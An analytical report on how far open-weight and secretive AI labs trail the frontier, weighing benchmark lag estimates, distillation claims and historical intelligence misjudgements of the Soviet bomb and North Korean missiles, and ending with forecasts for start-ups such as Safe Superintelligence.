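Epoch AI has documented that many Chinese labs have less than a tenth of their American rivals' computing power, which may hurt their models most on long practical tasks. CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern in an American model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was only four points behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but 24 points behind on the hacking test Cybench and 20 on SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss on its larger models' outputs, so distillation may still be a cause, but the pattern isn't limited to labs accused of copying.

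**Benchmark tuning.** Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 for popular benchmarks in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere. A lab can do this with or without a teacher model. Tuning would explain a shortfall on PortBench better than one on ExploitBench, which is public, so anyone can practise on it.

**Token limits.** CAISI stops each attempt at PortBench after 1 million weighted tokens. Text the model writes counts in full and text it reads counts for much less, so a model that reasons at length before every action will run out sooner. Token limits matter less for some results. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that on short hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using a larger set of tasks didn't change which closed models the open ones matched. On The Last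 Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like failing at a step than running out of tokens.

**Poor elicitation** can make a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best by writing suitable prompts and software around it. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Software can matter more. In late 2024, the best outside software raised the average success rate on one coding benchmark by almost 40% over a basic setup, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). UK AISI says it didn't optimise its setup for open-weight models and so probably underestimates them slightly.

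To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to test pairs of models on unseen tasks, where both models in a pair have the same base and compute but only one learned from a teacher. Until someone does this at a realistic scale, a poor held-out score justifies lowering an estimate of a lab's present capability, but not concluding that the lab distilled another developer's model.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

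Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from about three months to ten. Part of the disagreement is about which models and dates to compare, but it remains even for a single model. For GLM-5.2, the estimates are:

| Source | What the tests covered | Model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index of mostly public tests | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
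| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The 3.4-month estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which applies one commercial index to every model. UK AISI considers its longer lag estimate weaker evidence than its shorter one because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model with the necessary hacking skill can also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan.

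Public benchmarks tend to show a shorter lag between closed and open models than private benchmarks do. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For every 5% step in score, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that level. For instance, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same score levels 4.3 months later. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

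The authors suspect that open-model developers train their models to do well on public tests, but this may explain only part of the difference between public and private benchmarks. The private benchmarks also covered different subjects, and all three reasoning benchmarks, the category with the longest lag, were private. In addition, some evaluators run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

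Epoch AI (2026) gives the best-known short estimate, an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its index uses a method related to CAISI's to combine many benchmarks, but it assigns one difficulty to each benchmark instead of each task (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The index relies on public results, and Epoch AI warns that this probably understates the lag, since open models tend to do worse on private tests.

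The rule for counting how many months a model is behind matters as much as the tests. Epoch scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5 and Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) at 151.6. On these scores, K2.6 is more than eight months behind if the count starts at the release of GPT-5, which it outscores. CAISI counted this way when it compared V4-Pro with GPT-5. If the count starts in November, when a closed model first passed K2.6's level, K2.6 is five months behind.

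Epoch counts from the later date and applies a lenient rule, treating an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that allow for measurement error. If Epoch instead required the open model to score higher, its average lag would be six months. The lenient rule also makes it easier for a model with few test results to count as caught up, because its score is more uncertain.

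The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* argues that it moves in cycles. A frontier lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, such as the first reasoning models, and then other labs work out how to reproduce it. An average over several years can therefore differ from the current lag. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, while the LessWrong analysis found that the general lag had grown since R1. Both findings can be true because they cover different skills.

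All of these estimates cover only gaps that have already closed. A threshold enters the LessWrong average only after an open model reaches it. If no open model can build a complete exploit on ExploitBench, that failure doesn't affect the average, however long it lasts. UK AISI similarly warns that GLM-5.2's four-month lag doesn't predict when open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Anthropic's Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). He has an interest in the answer, but K3's results are consistent with a longer lag on the hardest tasks.

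### What a lag can and can't measure

A lag is a convenient summary of present capability if it is reported with the subject and the kind of test. A bank's security team that reads of a four-month lag in hacking learns that attackers can now download roughly what the best closed models offered four months ago, and that no company can switch it off. The team should still look at the individual results, because K3's one complete attack in ten matters more to the bank than an average.

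The lag is very weak evidence about a lab's independent capability. A lab that trained on each new American model soon after its release would stay a few months behind, because collecting the model's answers and training on them takes time. But a lab that worked entirely alone could have the same lag if it started later than the leaders and progressed at the same pace.

Held-out tests show whether a model really has an ability, but not where the ability came from. A relabelled copy of MiniMax M3 would score the same as the original on PortBench.

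The disappearance of a lab's lag behind the frontier would be better evidence of independence. If its model can do something that no other available model can, the lab can't have copied complete solutions from a teacher model, although it may have started from another developer's base model. CAISI's results for V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 provide no evidence of this kind. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were clearly behind the frontier in software and hacking. They were close to it in mathematics and science, but closed models had already reached similar scores in those subjects. K3 was well behind in hacking, the only subject CAISI tested it on.

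## Past estimates of secret weapons programmes that used foreign technology

For some secret weapons programmes, archives have since opened or missiles have flown, so historians can compare what analysts believed with what a programme had borrowed and what it had done itself. Nobody outside the labs can yet check most estimates of how much an AI lab borrowed, because the training records are private.

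### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane with special filters picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific. By 9 September, the CIA's *Report of Surveillance* (1949) listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause. Yet on 20 September, CIA analysts wrote in a memorandum (reprinted in CIA, 1994) that the Soviets could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one in mid-1953. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. Burr (2009) attributes the error to the isolation of the analysts' office, which had little contact with scientific intelligence.

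The forecast was more than a year old. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces it back to October 1946, when the same office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years the analysts increasingly favoured 1953, which narrowed the estimate but moved it further from the actual date.

The analysts had few facts about the Soviet programme, so they estimated its progress from Soviet resources and American experience. They thought they could measure the Soviet uranium supply. The best ore available to the United States was at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. The United States and Britain had also bought up most of the known foreign supply and restricted exports of equipment. In June 1947 the analysts therefore judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the first American one of December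 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts called January 1950, 31 months after their estimate, the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb.

The analysts also had evidence that the programme was much larger. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts believed that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which would run out in less than four years at that rate. They trusted the geological estimate of the reserves and decided that the calcium evidence must be misleading. But that estimate came from pre-war surveys,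 made when uranium had few uses and hardly anyone had looked for it.

A true report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the atomic project's lack of progress also misled American analysts. A CIA memorandum of July 1948 mentions it, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The project was indeed late, but its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so it could be well behind its own schedule and still be ahead of an outsider's forecast.

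The evidence had improved by July 1949, when the State Department (1949) had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, but not even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite. Either material can slow neutrons in a reactor that produces plutonium. With heavy water alone, the Soviets couldn't have had a bomb before mid-1951. Officials didn't rule out a graphite reactor, which was the kind the Soviets used.

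The analysts did much better once they knew the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), dated October of that year, worked backwards from the explosion and concluded that a plutonium reactor must have been running since about October 1948, when the reactor had actually started in June 1948.

### What espionage supplied

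According to Steury, the CIA's analysts still didn't think in July 1950 that the Soviets had benefited from spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, had confessed to passing on its secrets.

In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says the spy Klaus Fuchs warned the Soviets that plutonium atoms sometimes split by themselves, which can make a simple bomb go off too early. The Soviets hadn't discovered this because they had no plutonium to study. Fuchs also described in detail the American bomb that solved the problem. The first Soviet bomb copied that design because its makers were under pressure to work quickly.

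The Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium, and in August 1945 it didn't know where its uranium would come from. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium, mostly in Eastern Europe. Problems forced the engineers to shut down their first production reactor, and they had no highly enriched uranium, the other possible bomb material, until 1951. So the project ran two years late even though the engineers had the bomb design.

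Some of the most useful things taken from abroad were physical materials. In 1945 Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov thought it had saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved are fairly modest. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that they saved "months or even years", and Burr, drawing on Holloway's book, puts it at a year or two. Saving time on one part of a project may not shorten the whole project. If one team needs three years to design a bomb while another needs four to make the plutonium, spies who cut the design work to one year save no time overall, because the plutonium still takes four years.

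If Burr's figure is right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 even without spies, about two to three years before the CIA's most probable date. Undetected spying therefore explains between a quarter and a half of the CIA's error, and the rest came from underestimating what the Soviets could do themselves.

Other people had tried to forecast the date. Most of these examples come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the British one comes from Steury.

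| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 | About 2 years |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Up to 17 months |
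| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years |

Three of the five forecasts fall close to the date the Soviets might have reached without espionage. The physicists knew and respected some of their Soviet colleagues, and may have judged the Soviets' independent capability quite well. The British based a similar date on a supposed uranium shortage, so their agreement with the physicists is partly luck. Gordin warns that many people who said "five years" meant different things, including a working reactor, a first test and a sizeable stockpile.

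Groves made the worst forecast of the Soviet bomb, even though he knew more secrets than anyone else. Gordin thinks Groves was right that uranium and industry were the obstacles, but didn't foresee how much of a ruined economy Stalin would force into the project. An analyst who assumes a lab's budget is fixed can make the same mistake if a government decides to pay for whatever the lab needs.

### Missile tests and the five-year warning

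In 1995 the US intelligence agencies estimated that a new long-range missile threat to the United States was at least 15 years away. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment*, an article in favour of missile defence, criticises them for downplaying foreign assistance. According to a summary given at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, critics thought the agencies had assumed that foreign help wouldn't significantly speed up developing an intercontinental missile, that no country that had one would sell it, and that developing one required five years of flight tests. If all this was true, the United States would have years of warning, because long-range tests are easy to see.

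Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, to reassess the threat. In July 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission concluded unanimously in its report, *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

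They argued that foreign help makes a country's test history an unreliable guide to its capability. An engineer who invents an engine has to find its faults by firing and flying it. A country that buys the engine or hires the engineer benefits from tests that another country ran decades earlier, so its own test record can look too short for the missile it has.

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American intelligence hadn't expected the third stage, and the launch made the commission look prescient. North Korea didn't test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, and by then neither Iran nor Iraq had tested one.

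The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". The commission counted five years from a decision to acquire the missiles, but it also claimed that North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles that could reach the United States. Its defenders can say that North Korea decided much later, but that claim makes their defence weak. The warning was wrong by 14 years if the five years began in 1998, and no outsider could have shown it to be wrong if they began at some unknown later date.

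The 1995 estimate correctly forecast that no new country would have a working intercontinental missile by 2010, but it assumed that a country would first need five years of tests. That assumption failed in July 2017, when North Korea's missile reached intercontinental range on its first flight. The commission was right that a visible test history can mislead, but wrong about how soon this would matter. Five years of tests could still be a reasonable requirement for a dependable weapon, since a missile that has flown twice may be unreliable.

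### North Korea's new engine

The speed of North Korea's missile progress in 2017 started an argument about where its new engine came from. Many of its intermediate-range missiles had failed in 2016, but a different missile with the new engine flew successfully in May 2017. The intercontinental missile that followed in July used the same type of engine.

In August 2017 Michael Elleman, a missile expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, argued that North Korea had obtained engines from the RD-250 family through illicit dealers in Russia or Ukraine. The RD-250 was a Soviet design associated with factories in both countries. In photographs, North Korea's engine resembled it, and few other engines had the same combination of propellants and thrust. Elleman also thought no country could have developed such a powerful engine so quickly and with so few visible failures.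 North Korea had certainly been looking for this technology, since Ukraine caught two North Koreans trying to obtain secret missile documents in 2011.

American intelligence officials disagreed, telling Reuters that North Korea didn't need to import engines and could probably make them itself. Ukraine denied supplying any, and its space agency said the factory had made these engines only for rockets used by Russia and had stopped in 2001. The original RD-250 has two combustion chambers and the North Korean engine had one, so somebody had redesigned it. Elleman thought experienced engineers from the former Soviet Union had probably done this, but his critics thought North Korea's own engineers could have.

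Later missiles fit both accounts of the design. In November 2017 North Korea flew a larger missile with two engine chambers, an arrangement even more like the RD-250's. In 2022 it flew a still larger one with four. These flights make it less likely that North Korea relied only on a small stock of smuggled engines, because each launch uses up its engines and the country kept building bigger missiles around them. It may have imported a few, learned from them and then made its own, but outsiders still can't say when production began.

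The two sides mostly disagreed about where the engine was made, since even an engine made entirely in North Korea could have a Soviet design. A similar question arises in AI with Kimi K2, for which Moonshot reused DeepSeek's published architecture but reports pretraining its own weights. An outsider can settle whether it did so by comparing the two models' weights, whereas Elleman had to work from photographs.

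### Underestimating and overestimating borrowed technology

The CIA underestimated the Soviet programme partly because it missed or discounted the programme's use of foreign technology. After Fuchs confessed, some Americans instead overestimated Soviet progress on the hydrogen bomb, fearing that his information had given the Soviets a head start. The physicist Edward Teller even thought they might be well ahead of the United States.

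Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes how Russian archives settled the question of how much Fuchs's information helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Fuchs had passed on an early American design that didn't work, and Soviet scientists tried until early 1954 to build a practical bomb from it, without success. Bethe had predicted in 1952 that the design would fail for them as it had for the Americans. Fuchs had also given them the idea of radiation implosion, which later proved essential, but neither side understood its importance at the time. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, was an original design by Andrei Sakharov.

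Fuchs, a very good source, supplied both designs. The plutonium bomb design was valuable because it worked and because the Soviets were building the reactors to make the plutonium. The hydrogen bomb design had neither advantage. An analyst who knows only that a programme has a spy, a supplier or a teacher model can't tell which case it resembles. It helps to list every step the programme has to complete, then ask which steps the borrowed technology covers and how long the others will take.

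The people making these judgements also had a stake in the result. Gordin notes that the US Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb early, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it late. Each could find evidence for its view.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The Soviets could not use a stolen bomb design until they had plutonium, and the industrial work needed to produce it delayed them. Model weights can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so a company that downloads Kimi K3 has all of its abilities as soon as it has the hardware to run it. Estimators therefore can't count on a comparable delay when they assess a lab's present capability. Industrial work matters more for independent capability, because downloaded weights don't give a lab the means to pretrain its next base model.

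A lab can also keep building on copied weights after the supply stops, because one download can be the starting point for any number of models. By contrast, if North Korea had relied on imported engines, an analyst who knew how many it had bought could have worked out the most missiles it could launch. Distillation is closer to Fuchs's reports, since the lab has to do some training before the borrowed answers are useful. But that training can be very short, as Muennighoff and colleagues found with s1.

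Borrowed AI technology goes out of date sooner than a borrowed bomb design. The American design of 1945 still made a powerful bomb in 1949, but a four-year-old language model is far behind the frontier. A lab that relies on borrowing to stay close to the leaders has to keep borrowing, so analysts need to know both what it has already taken and whether its access will continue.

The numbers from the weapons cases don't transfer to AI labs. Gordin points out that no country has ever built an atomic bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. The Soviets took four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, even with a working design, captured uranium and hundreds of thousands of workers. AI labs often reproduce a new kind of model within months, for less than the first developer spent. Borrowing saved the Soviets a year or two, but that is no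 basis for assuming it saves an AI lab the same amount of time.

Because they came second, the Soviets knew for certain that a bomb could work, an advantage Steury considers incalculable. Labs that built reasoning models after OpenAI's o1 had the same kind of certainty, and no company could have taken that away by closing accounts or withholding weights.

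## Estimating labs that release nothing

Anyone estimating the capabilities of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has to rely on indirect evidence, much as CIA analysts studied uranium supplies and calcium shipments before the first Soviet nuclear test because they had no bomb to examine. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and no releases before it. According to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, SSI had still published no model, product or paper 28 months later. FutureSearch has nonetheless tried to estimate its progress.

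### What outsiders can still see

Money is the easiest input to trace. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and, by FutureSearch's count, $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, or about $8 billion in all. The Nvidia figure is uncertain. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that neither company disclosed the amount and that an anonymous source put it at several billion dollars.

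Funding limits how many chips and researchers a lab can pay for, but investors often invest before there is a model to judge. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released anything, and it conceded that its first model was not the strongest available.

Electric power is a better guide to how much a lab can train. FutureSearch expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2028. Nvidia's recent chips each need roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and perform roughly 900 trillion useful operations a second. That much power would run about 145,000 such chips, which could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This is roughly a hundred times the estimate for pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so SSI would have enough compute for a very large training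 run, though it might not know how to use it.

Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whose work runs inside, which makes it harder to estimate the computing power of labs that rent. Reflection AI, for example, pays about $150 million a month for chips on SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus. FutureSearch notes that either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so an estimate of Reflection's computing power could be badly out of date within about three months.

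Staff profiles show how a lab is growing. Reflection went from about 60 people to 230 in less than a year. SSI has about 50, and FutureSearch could publicly verify only two of them as former senior staff of the three biggest labs. SSI's small staff may mean that it can't recruit or that it has chosen to stay small.

Business partners may have seen a lab's private results. Nvidia presumably looked at some of SSI's research before investing. But Nvidia could profit even if the research failed, since it also sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* predicts that SSI will repay the investment by buying them.

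Leaks about SSI have been misleading so far. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the most important new model of the year. He didn't name it. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, connected SSI to his post and to an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its training ends. Globes described how SSI had apparently done this, by letting the model change its own weights as it reads.

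No launch followed. Baker's claim was the only rumour that named SSI in its original form. It made the vaguer rumours easier to read as confirmation, so together they looked like several pieces of evidence. Two of the people involved also had a financial stake in the company.

### Forecasts for six start-ups

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when each of six well-funded start-ups will first have a frontier model. Each forecast is a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch gives it an 80% chance of containing the true date.

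| Lab | Money raised | Forecast compute, end of 2028 | Median date for a frontier model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
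| Discovery Loop | First round still open | 0.21 GW | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | 0.028 GW | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

FutureSearch estimates these dates by judgement, without a formula for converting gigawatts into years. For SSI, it starts from the Nvidia deal, which both companies say will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. It then allows time for at least one very large training run on the new chips and for outsiders to learn of the result. SSI must also catch up with competitors that have bigger data centres and millions of users to learn from.

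The compute figure is itself a forecast, with a range from 0.06 to 1.09 gigawatts. At the low end, SSI could do about a fifth as much training as at the median, and at the high end nearly four times as much.

FutureSearch (2025) says it also co-authored the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. *AI 2027* credits it with independent forecasting on timelines, takeoff and revenue. This matters because the forecasts for start-ups depend on how fast the leaders move. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six start-ups has "anything serious". Someone who expects the leaders to slow down should probably choose earlier dates for all six start-ups.

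Thinking Machines has three times SSI's forecast compute but a later median date. FutureSearch attributes this to the weakness of Inkling, which anyone could test. SSI might have had an equally weak model in July and kept it private. If so, keeping it private gave SSI an earlier date than its work justifies. A fairer method would assume that SSI's first model is about as good as similar labs' first models until there is evidence otherwise.

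### How to judge a model nobody can test

A forecast needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. FutureSearch (2026) accepts either of two kinds of evidence that a lab has a frontier model:

- one of the lab's models appears in the top five of the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis
- for an unreleased model, credible reporting and at least one independent expert assessment establish that it is comparable to the current best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

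FutureSearch's example of the second way to qualify is Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders recognised as a frontier model before its launch. FutureSearch thinks SSI will almost certainly have to qualify this way.

The rule is based on when outsiders learn that a lab has succeeded, which may be much later than when it succeeds. Anthropic gave selected outsiders access to Mythos, but if SSI built an equally good model in 2029 and showed it to nobody, the forecast would still count SSI as not having one. The April 2031 estimate therefore combines the time SSI needs to build such a model with the delay before experts can confirm it. Only the first matters to a government worried about what SSI can do.

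The two kinds of evidence also set different standards. In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places, so a released model as good as Google's best would have failed. An unreleased model that good could pass, because it only has to be comparable to Google's best.

Acquisitions also complicate the estimates, because FutureSearch treats a lab that another company buys as one that reaches the frontier very late or never. Yet a buyer may want a lab because its research is going well. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and the press has reported talks between Nvidia and Reflection. The late end of the ranges therefore includes both outcomes in which a lab fails and outcomes in which it does well enough to be bought.

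Between August and October, the median date for SSI moved from early 2029 to April 2031. A rumoured August launch did not happen, but FutureSearch had called the rumour very weak evidence at the time. FutureSearch attributes a delay of only "a few months" to the obstacles that all challengers face. A two-year shift on so little news suggests that the median date is fragile, though the shift is small compared with a range of nearly 12 years.

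Some of the evidence behind the forecasts is also in doubt. FutureSearch gives an 8% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, down from 38% in August. It says the chance isn't zero because Sutskever softened his stance in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. FutureSearch dates that interview to July 2026, but 机器之心 dates a long interview with Patel to November 2025. If these are the same interview, it took place well before the Nvidia deal and is poor evidence of a new plan.

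Only one forecast can be checked against a result so far. In August, FutureSearch forecast that Reflection would release its flagship open-weight model around 25 January 2027, with a 10% chance of a release by 15 October 2026. Reflection published the weights of Beam 1.0 on 16 October, just inside the 80% range. It's unclear whether Beam should count, because FutureSearch later described it as a quick preview and the question had explicitly excluded warm-up releases. If the flagship is a larger model that Reflection releases in early 2027, the original forecast will have been accurate.

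### Could a lab hide a large advance?

FutureSearch's dates allow for SSI succeeding in private, but not for how likely any lab is to keep such a thing quiet.

A company might want to keep its best model secret. If the model speeds up research, the company may gain more by using it internally than by selling it, and it can sell customers an older one. Publicity could make rivals race harder or lead a government to intervene. Secrecy also gets easier if AI systems do most of the research, because fewer people know about it. A company can monitor everything its AI systems write and delete their records afterwards, which it could hardly do with several hundred researchers. An employee who did speak out might not convince anyone, since people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI.

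On the other hand, frontier training needs large amounts of power, thousands of chips and billions of dollars. Staff leave for rival labs and talk, and foreign intelligence services are watching. A company without customers loses revenue and the chance to learn how people use its models, and it has to persuade investors to keep funding it.

SSI has weakened the argument about investors by raising billions without a product, but it may not be able to do so indefinitely. Globes reports estimates that some investors are pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch. FutureSearch puts the cost of frontier training runs in the billions, so $8 billion wouldn't pay for many.

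A state doesn't need investors and can punish staff who talk. It still needs chips and electricity, which other countries can look for. But American analysts knew of the Soviet bomb project and still misjudged how far it had got. Similarly, a state with a secret AI programme would probably find it easier to hide how good its models are than to hide that the programme exists.

Mythos offers some evidence of how far ahead an unreleased model can be. In April 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding it, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. UK AISI's tests found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders first learned of Mythos in late March, when draft material from Anthropic leaked, so its visible lead over released models in cyberattack capability lasted only weeks.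 Anthropic may have had Mythos for some time before the leak, but OpenAI may also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

DeepSeek's lead with the R1-series model that helped train V3 was similar, because R1 came out about a month after V3.

These leads are short, but both developers soon announced their models. A model that a lab hid for three years would not be among the examples, because nobody would know about it. The two cases are therefore better evidence of the ordinary delay before a release than of deliberate concealment. An analyst should assume that any serious lab has a model weeks or months ahead of its latest public one, and should treat a lead of years as possible, though no example is known yet.

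### Start-ups that scored below models they could have downloaded

A hidden lab can download a capable model without making a great discovery of its own, so its present capability should be at least that of the best open-weight model its hardware can run. This lower bound is useful because a lab's own models can be worse, as the first models from two well-funded start-ups were.

The comparison has to use one version of the Intelligence Index, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. Inkling scored 41 when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Its score was 25 by October and 12 by November, although its weights hadn't changed. The scores below are all from November 2026, when Artificial Analysis was using version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests of skills including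 coding, physics and office work.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
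| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 975 billion | 41 billion | 12 |

Reflection couldn't have used all of these; Moonshot, for example, published K3.1 Pro's weights only after Beam's release. But MiMo-V2.6-Pro was already the leading open-weight model when Beam came out, and it scores 12 points higher than Beam. Qwen3.8 27B, which Willison was praising in August, scores two points higher than Beam with about a twentieth of the parameters.

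The evidence for Inkling is less direct, because none of the other models in the table were out when it launched in July. The fairest available comparison is with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. In August, Willison reported that Qwen3.8 27B was one point behind GLM-5.2, and in November Qwen scored eight points more than Inkling. Unless GLM-5.2 does much worse than Qwen on the new tests, Thinking Machines could have downloaded a clearly better model than the one it released. The Decoder also reported at launch that Inkling trailed China's best open models.

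A shortage of compute doesn't explain these results. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. With 23 billion active parameters, its training compute works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the same as DeepSeek's V3. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than V4-Pro.

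Both companies had reasons to release their own models anyway. Thinking Machines wanted a model that customers could easily adapt. Reflection emphasised efficiency, claiming that Beam matched GLM-5.2 on difficult reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the computation. Help Net Security advises treating that figure as a rough guide, because Reflection's formula leaves out the computation used for processing the prompt and for attention. Reflection also has agreements with the Pentagon, which may not want a model built on Chinese weights. Labs also learn how to pretrain better models by pretraining one themselves, even if the result is mediocre.

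Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 31, compared with 12 for Inkling, and came out about four months later with fewer parameters. The company had said that its next model would use only its own post-training data. If that is true of Inkling 2 Small, the improvement is good evidence of the company's independent capability.

A lab's own first model can be a poor guide both to its next model and to its present capability, since the lab may already have a better model on its servers. The lower bound may be too high for a lab that refuses to use other developers' weights, out of pride or for security. For such a lab, the bound describes the capability it could have within a few days of deciding to use them.

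### An illustrative estimate

Suppose Lab X, an invented institute, has published nothing, but analysts have learned from its suppliers that it has 5,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H800, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Every figure for Lab X is illustrative.

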